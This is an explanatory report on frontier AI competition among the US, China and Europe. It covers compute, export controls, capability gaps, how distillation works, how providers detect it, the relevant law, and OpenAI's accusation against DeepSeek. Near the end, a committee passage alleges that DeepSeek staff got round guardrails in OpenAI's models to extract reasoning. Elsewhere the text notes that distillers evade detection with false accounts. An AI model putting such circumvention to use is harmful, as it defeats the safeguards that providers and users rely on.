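# American, Chinese and European competition in frontier AI, and the accusations of theft between the developers

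## Who competes at the frontier, and what each side depends on

Developers in the United States, China and Europe compete to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2025, several of these companies and their governments have accused one another of stealing the technology. Most of the accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. What a developer could gain by copying a rival depends on how far behind it is and what it cannot get by other means.

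### The developers

Four American companies have led the field for most of the period. Anthropic, which builds Claude, and OpenAI, which builds the GPT models, are both in San Francisco. Google builds Gemini, partly in London, where its AI laboratory DeepMind is based. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, builds Grok. Meta joined the leading group in 2026 with its Muse Spark models.

China has more companies close behind, and their ranking changes from month to month. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Its R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025 because it cost less than similar American models, as Chan and Castillo recount in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). DeepSeek previewed a successor, V4, in April 2026. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, builds Kimi. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, builds Qwen, and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, sells models under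 its own name. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, builds the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Europe has one contender, Mistral of Paris. Mistral describes its newest model, ML4, as the strongest open-weight model outside China, as Euronews reported in *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026). This implies that Chinese open-weight models are better.

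### Chips, data, staff and money

To train a frontier model, a developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions and reasons. Developers use the same chips to train models, serve customers and run experiments, so a company short of computing power, or "compute", must ration it among the three.

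The countries differ most in computing power. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, leaving 12% for everyone else, including Europe, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main supplier, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

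The shortage is visible in estimates of training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, is 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as much. Both figures are rough, and Epoch AI labels the one for GPT-5 speculative. Yet the Kimi model scored 145 on the institute's capability index, close to GPT-5's 150. This is partly because later models need less compute as methods improve and spread. How much distillation also contributed is one of the main disputes in the field.

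Chinese labs have the skilled staff they need. Anthropic, a competitor that campaigns for tighter controls on China, credits them with "world-class talent" and says that only compute holds them back. All sides also have enough ordinary text, much of which developers collect from the web. The worked problems and demonstrations used in post-training are scarcer, but a stronger model's answers can substitute for them.

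Money is harder to compare. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion (Caixin Global, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes the Chinese start-ups as short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba, one of the largest spenders in China, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in three years. The shortage of capital may be easing, however, and Chinese developers can now raise money far more easily than they can buy Nvidia's best chips. CAISI puts Z.ai's revenue for 2025 at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion, about 600 times that revenue and up from $7 billion at its listing six months earlier. Moonshot has told its investors that it plans to list in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report that Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *On Kimi K3*.

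### How the export controls work

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring one to ship the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment that makes them, to China. The rule applies to all Chinese buyers and covers products above set technical thresholds, chiefly for computing performance. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and in 2023 the department changed the limits to cover them. The controls also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that extension they would achieve little, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's chips.

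The US government can still approve chip sales under a licence requirement, and it has loosened the rules as well as tightened them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved customers in China, with the government taking a quarter of the proceeds.

The Commerce Department also restricts exports to specific foreign organisations, which it names on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to these organisations, and usually also need one for goods that others in the same country may buy freely. Officials often presume that they will refuse the application. The department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to the list in January 2025.

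After being added to the Entity List, Z.ai still raised money in Hong Kong and released GLM-5.2. CAISI, itself part of the Commerce Department, downloaded the model's parameters from the public website Hugging Face to test it. The list restricts what a company may receive from American suppliers, but does not in itself forbid Americans to use what the company has already published. Being added to the list remains a threat, however. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese firms that copy American models on an industrial scale, as reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

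Analysts disagree about whether the controls achieve their purpose. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) finds in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that they have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power, which Chinese developers try to close by smuggling chips and by using hardware abroad remotely. (A US rule of November 2026 deals with overseas data centres.) A writer in Lawfare, a journal of national security law, objects that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of escalating restrictions, and suggests that the controls may have hastened this by forcing Chinese firms to become efficient. Both the deficit and the narrowing can be real, because a country that falls behind in chips can still catch up in models if it does more with each chip or learns from those who have more of them. The narrowing does not show what would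 have happened without the controls, and nobody has a good way of measuring that.

### Closed services and open weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models on their own servers and sell access by subscription or by the token. Nobody else can sell the same products, so the companies can recover their enormous outlay. They can also refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by letting anyone download and run the trained parameters under a licence. CAISI points out that users who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that nobody can recall a model after its release.

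Open release is more attractive to a company that is behind and short of chips, because customers who run the model on their own machines supply their own compute. A Western bank that would never send its documents to a server in Beijing can run a Chinese model in its own data centre. The developer gives up some revenue, but it gains users and reputation quickly and can still charge for a version that it hosts. Open release also fits Beijing's policy, which according to Chan aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. Mistral makes a similar offer to Europeans under the name of "sovereignty", selling them a model that no foreign company or government can switch off.

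The division between open and closed models is only partly national. Alibaba sells Qwen3-Max only as a service, and Mistral did the same with Mistral Medium 3. OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, it scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. So companies on both sides tend to give away models when doing so won't hurt their business much. The Trump administration has threatened Chinese developers but defended open-weight development, since American businesses and researchers also rely on open-weight models.

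Price is the other attraction of Chinese models, though they are not always cheaper. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. By July 2026 some American companies were underselling the Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured a cost per task of $0.32 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $0.21 for OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna. Among more capable models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $0.94, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 $2.75.

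### How far apart the models are

Three organisations publish the most useful general comparisons. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, its Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis does the same with a smaller set that leans towards practical work. Its *AI Trends* page lists nine tests in the current version, including software tasks, scientific problems and questions scored to penalise guessing. The firm's figures from different months are not fully consistent. GPT-5.5 scored 60 in April 2026, according to the firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), but in July Artificial Analysis (2026) called Kimi K3, which scored 57, comparable to GPT-5.5.

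CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together, gives each field of knowledge equal weight, and converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about 14 out of 15 tasks of the kind that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI expresses the gap as time by estimating when the American frontier was at the Chinese model's current level.

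AISI makes comparable measurements for hacking skills alone. AISI's figure of July 2026 concerns open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier, from 2023 | 7 months behind on average; range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months behind on average |
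| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which is 6 months older |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 57 points; Claude Fable 5 has 60 |
| AISI | Best open-weight model on hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated network attacks, released October 2026 | Similar to Claude Mythos 5, which is 4 months older |

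Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test is no longer hard enough to separate them. PortBench, whose tasks CAISI has kept private, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Kimi K3's results are similarly uneven. It beat every American model at designing web pages, as judged by human preference, but solved about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, where some American models came close to 90%, as The Decoder reported. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

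The size of the gap also depends on who picks the tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. Public test questions can end up in training data, and companies publish their better results. CAISI has a possible conflict of interest, because its parent department runs the export controls. But it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and the British figures for hacking are similar.

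The gap looks smallest when measured as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These are differences in score, and there is no fixed rule for converting them into months. Near the top of a scale, gaining a few points can take a great deal of difficult work.

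Even a lag stated in months depends on how one measures it, because companies release models at intervals and a Chinese model seldom matches an American one exactly. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, writes that one can measure the lag from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, from the nearest below, or from smooth lines through all the results. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which falls between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is therefore five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if measured from GPT-5.

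Estimates of the gap also depend on when it was measured. Before July 2026, American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). When Kimi K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, an argument the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce repeated in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Mowshowitz noted that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Later rankings supported his reading. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models. A lag of four to eight months in general ability fits the evidence best, with Chinese models closer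 in some kinds of coding and further behind in the hardest mathematics. These comparisons leave out any models the companies keep to themselves, which outsiders cannot test.

Europe is further behind, though few measurements exist. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below DeepSeek's R1 (139), released that January, and well below OpenAI's o3 (147), released that April. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports scores of 57 for the leading American models and 54 for the best Chinese one in April 2026. Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026) reproduces a score of 27 for Mistral Small 4, but comparing that model with the leaders exaggerates Europe's lag, because Mistral built it to be small and cheap.

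### What each side needs from the others

Chinese developers want American chips, which they obtain by licence, smuggling or renting them abroad. If the accusations are right, some developers also depend on the answers of American models.

American companies in turn use Chinese models, because they are cheap and can be adapted. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to the Lawfare article. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the share in the wider market is surely lower. But large companies use Chinese models too. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A ban on Chinese models would therefore hurt some American businesses,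 which helps explain why Washington has threatened one more often than it has acted.

Europe depends on the United States and China for the most capable models, and both want its companies as customers. Its own leverage comes from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. The American restrictions on China's chip industry would be much less effective without Dutch cooperation, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship those machines to China. ASML also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025.

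## How a model is trained on a rival's answers, and what the law says

A developer that is short of chips can save part of the cost of post-training by having its model imitate a stronger one. This technique, called distillation, is ordinary, and companies use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Kobie reports in *What is AI distillation?* (2026) that even the American security agencies that accused Chinese firms of abusing it in September 2026 called it "legitimate and useful". The accusations concern unauthorised distillation, which the stronger model's owner forbids.

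### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000, and turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. But the probabilities that a trained model gives to wrong answers are informative too, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, and a far smaller one of being a carrot. A second model, called the student, learns which things resemble each other by being trained to reproduce these probabilities.

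Such probabilities are usually too small to have much effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues softened them with a "temperature", T. If the teacher's score for answer i is vᵢ, the softened probability is

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability close to one, and gives two wrong answers probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. At T = 3 the two small probabilities become roughly one in a hundred and one in a thousand, which is enough for the student to learn from.

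The student has its own scores, which give softened probabilities qᵢ by the same formula. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. Hinton and colleagues used a measure that differs from the divergence only by an amount the student cannot change. They multiplied it by T² because softening shrinks the corrections to the student by about that factor. They also added a smaller term that rewards the correct answer where it is known.

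In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then trained the small network the same way on examples with every 3 removed. After they corrected a single parameter that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

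### Learning from text alone

A paid service sends its customers text but not the scores the model used to generate it, so they do not know p and cannot compute the KL divergence. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples of models with text-only access. Some services have also returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but these leave out nearly all of the vocabulary.

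The student can still learn from the text. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training corrects the student most where it gave the teacher's token a low probability. The formula is the KL divergence with p set to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. Researchers call this "hard" distillation, and the version that uses the teacher's full probabilities "soft", according to *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation.

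Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out the text-only method for translation. They trained the student on one translation of each sentence, to which the teacher gave a high probability. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible translation, but there are far too many to list. In one test, the chosen translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average. Yet students trained this way translated English to German better than students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each word.

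A text answer carries less information than the teacher's probabilities, but a distiller can partly make up for this by collecting more answers. If the teacher samples its answers from p, the average loss over many answers equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so both methods train the student toward the same result. Training on text alone takes many more answers, which is one reason the accusers count exchanges in the millions.

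A distiller can also use the stronger model as a judge. The distiller's own model writes the answers and the rival's model grades them, as Sokhansanj notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

### DeepSeek's experiment of 2025

The best-known published example is DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The engineers gave an intermediate version of R1 problems mostly in mathematics and programming, sampled several answers to each and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 examples with reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, some of them taken from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model.

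The complete set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek put the cost of producing it at $10,000, for 5,000 hours of GPU time. Buying the same amount of text from a paid service at, say, $10 per million tokens would cost about $43,000, plus the cost of discarded answers. Both sums are a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

DeepSeek then trained six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples, using the text-only loss. To test whether the teacher's examples had helped, the engineers trained a fresh copy of one of the six, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

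| Test | Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test and took far less computation to train. Leading models now solve nearly every AIME-style problem, so these scores are dated, and later experiments have complicated the comparison.

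Part of the difference came from DeepSeek's recipe for reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025) reports an improved recipe that brought the same Qwen model to 50% on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps, still far below the distilled model's 72.6%. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Further distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. A rival with a paid account could not have done this further distillation, which used the teacher's full scores for possible next tokens. Alibaba had those scores because it owned both models.

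Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a range of small models on the same mathematics questions by distillation and by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning gave better results in almost every case. However, their teacher had 14 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and a student gains less from a teacher that is not much more capable. The best results came from distillation followed by reinforcement learning.

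Combining distillation with reinforcement learning probably works because the two methods improve different things. Distillation increases the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning mainly makes it succeed more often on the first attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern for a model distilled from R1, and Javaheri and colleagues saw it too. A capable company would therefore use a rival's answers to prepare its model for its own reinforcement learning. That makes it hard to tell how much of the finished model's ability came from the rival.

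### What the student learns, and what it does not

Distillation transfers habits well. A student model quickly picks up the layout of an answer, the tone, and the practice of working step by step and checking the result. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5's text, and an automatic judge rated its replies to ordinary chat prompts as comparable to GPT-5's. That rating reflects style more than ability on hard problems. Tool use also transfers, because a model writes the command as text when it searches the web or runs a program, so a record of a teacher at work shows the student which tool to call and how.

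Reasoning traces are especially valuable. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, compared training on them to learning mathematics from a book that works through every step instead of one that prints only the answers, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hide their models' full traces and show customers a summary.

Training on another model's answers transfers knowledge less well than mathematical skill. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME mathematics problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, solved 16.0%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the student scored 33.8% and Claude 65.0%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A small model has little room to store facts, and even 800,000 answers contain only a fraction of the teacher's knowledge.

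Long tasks are difficult too. The student learns from situations the teacher encountered, but its own mistakes may lead it into situations the teacher never demonstrated. Reinforcement learning helps because the model practises recovering from its own errors.

### How distillation differs from stealing files

Someone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) has the model itself and can run it the same day. Stolen code or internal documents reveal how the developer built it. A developer that distils the model gets none of these. It collects the model's answers to its prompts and uses them to train its own model, which must already be reasonably good. The aim is similar behaviour rather than an exact copy, and *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) states this aim formally.

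One can still argue that the distiller takes what matters in a model, and this is what companies mean when they speak of theft. Hinton and colleagues suggested that a network's knowledge lies less in its parameters than in how it maps inputs to outputs, and distillation copies part of that mapping. Sokhansanj replies that calling distillation theft is effective rhetoric but inaccurate, because the distiller never enters the company's internal systems.

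### How providers detect it, and where errors enter

Providers look for unusual patterns in their records. An account may send thousands of similar prompts that work systematically through a subject, ask for reasoning at every step, or send prompts at a steady rate day and night. Groups of accounts may share payment details or network addresses, or be active at the same times. Distillers respond by using false names, buying access through resellers, and spreading their requests so that no single account stands out. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account.

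To accuse a company based on such patterns, the provider has to make four inferences, any of which can be wrong: that the accounts are collecting training data, that they work together, that the company controls them, and that it trained a model on the answers.

Honest customers also send large batches of similar prompts, for instance to sort documents or test a model. Because distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 accounts in a million belong to distillers, and that the detector catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts will belong to distillers. A provider therefore needs more evidence before it closes an account, and more still before it names a company as a distiller.

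Unrelated customers may share payment details only because they used the same reseller. Attributing account activity to an organisation is harder still. A network address at a company's office is good evidence that someone there used the service, but that person may have been using it to write ordinary software. A contractor may also collect answers and sell them to several developers.

The provider's records cannot show what a customer did with an answer after it left the provider's servers. The suspected student may offer clues, such as calling itself by the teacher's name or repeating the teacher's characteristic phrases. But the web contains so much AI-written text that a model can pick up such habits there even if its developer never queried the teacher. A provider can also watermark its answers by adding a slight statistical bias to the choice of words, which a student may inherit.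 This would be stronger evidence, though a distiller may be able to remove the watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports tests of removal methods.

Providers could catch more distillation by sharing information, since a distiller may use several services at once. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says they share little because they are unsure what American competition law allows rivals to exchange. It argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies but acknowledges that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the firms that say they are the victims. Those firms compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the accusers' records.

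### The routes under American law

The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler told the *New York Times* in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation of this kind was illegal (reported by her firm, Beck Reed Riden, in *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that much depends on how the distiller gained access to the teacher model.

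**Breach of contract** is the most direct claim, because most commercial services forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a developer that obtained the answers from a reseller can say it never agreed. The provider must also prove who acted, which account they used, what they intended and what measurable harm they caused, according to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* includes among the hurdles that US federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims that would in effect create a new form of copyright.

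American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so it does not cover an answer that a model wrote by itself. The US Copyright Office reviewed the protection of AI output in January 2025 and saw no need to change the law, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. Even if an answer qualified, OpenAI would have trouble claiming the copyright, because its terms give the user ownership of the output, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out. Copyright does protect a company's program code, but distillation does not copy code. Philipp's *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under current law. American AI companies also defend their own training on other people's books as fair use, and a distiller could make the same argument.

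A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training methods qualify easily, but answers that the company sells to anyone with an account do not. American law also generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained fairly. Guan considers reverse engineering through a public interface presumptively lawful, but finds the line between it and "improper means" blurred.

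A provider's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed against a firm that had copied huge numbers of insurance quotes from a public website. The court accepted that copying enough of the quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. Sokhansanj doubts that this extends to distillation, because the case concerned a proprietary database and copied code. He thinks a claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained hidden reasoning traces or full token probabilities, but in July 2026 he knew of no evidence that they had. Two months later, the American agencies alleged that Chinese companies were extracting "restricted proprietary functionalities", which would strengthen the trade-secret argument if proven.

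**Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone who is allowed to see certain information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who only ignores the terms of service therefore probably does not break it either. That changes once the provider has shut the customer out. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to reach protected records. Sokhansanj considers the CFAA the most promising route against distillers who return under false identities after a provider has cut them off. The provider would still have to link the new accounts to the old ones, and both to a company.

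Patent law is poorly suited to these cases, because a developer can train on a model's answers without using a patented method. Whichever law a provider sues under, a company in China with few assets in the United States can ignore an American judgment, which helps explain why the providers have sought sanctions from the US government.

### Chinese and European law

European law raises similar obstacles. Copyright requires an author's own intellectual creation, which also suggests that the author must be human. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) connects the question with the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which expressly allows people to learn secrets by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product. The EU also gives database makers a separate right, but that right rewards investment in gathering existing data, not in generating new data, so it probably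 does not cover a model's answers.

Chinese law is in some ways more favourable to providers. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, but gave it to the user who wrote the prompts, not the model's developer. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, is more useful to providers. It forbids businesses to use fraud or bypass technical protections to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds. Its wording could cover mass distillation through false accounts. But an American company would have to persuade a Chinese court of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

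## OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of unauthorised distillation. This was the first such accusation to attract wide attention. OpenAI added to the accusation in a letter to a congressional committee, which published part of the letter that April, and in a memo to the same committee in February 2026.

### The release of R1

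DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had made R1 by training V3, a general-purpose model it had published a month earlier, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. R1 came close to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was then selling, on many tests, and anyone could download R1 for free. DeepSeek's chatbot app quickly rose to the top of Apple's American App Store, according to Stoyanovich's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee, *DeepSeek*. Investors sold technology shares heavily on 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting almost $600 billion from its market value. Many of the shares began to recover the next day, according to Data Center Dynamics.

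Investors had assumed a leading model cost billions of dollars to develop, and press reports put the cost of DeepSeek's at $5.6 million. That figure covered renting chips for V3's final training run but left out earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips DeepSeek owned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said V3 was not as cheap as people thought and did not fundamentally change the economics of language models.

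### What OpenAI disclosed in January 2025

OpenAI made its accusation through the *Financial Times* on 29 January 2025. It had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025), which relays the newspaper's story. In its own, more cautious statement, OpenAI said it was "aware of and reviewing" indications of distillation, as quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). It declined to give details, AIN (2025) reported.

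Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets software query a model automatically. This observation is another part of the case against DeepSeek, although large volumes alone do not prove distillation.

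David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further than OpenAI, claiming "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he published none of it. In *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, Nolan (2025) pointed out that the charge would be hard to prove without DeepSeek's internal data, and that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users. A distiller therefore could not have copied o1's full reasoning traces from the screen.

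Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that some OpenAI researchers believed several rivals, not only DeepSeek, were using o1 to generate training data. The report cites a person who had spoken to the researchers. In January 2025, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published account records, samples of the queries or a comparison of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models. The only clue outsiders could check was that V3 often called itself ChatGPT, which it could also have learned from text on the web.

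### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by its Republican and Democratic leaders. It gave the first specific description of DeepSeek's alleged conduct. According to the committee, DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and bought "dozens of accounts" through a network of international banking channels to hide who they were. American industry leaders told the committee they had "high confidence" that this had happened, but the committee named only OpenAI.

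The committee quoted a letter in which OpenAI made three main allegations:

- DeepSeek employees had got round the guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning.
- They had used OpenAI's models to grade other models' answers and to filter and rewrite training data.
- R1's answers resembled those of OpenAI's models in their phrases and in the structure of their reasoning.

The quoted passage gives no dates, no number of exchanges, no examples of the similar phrases and no measure of their similarity. A footnote gives the source as a document "on file with the Select Committee", so readers cannot check it.

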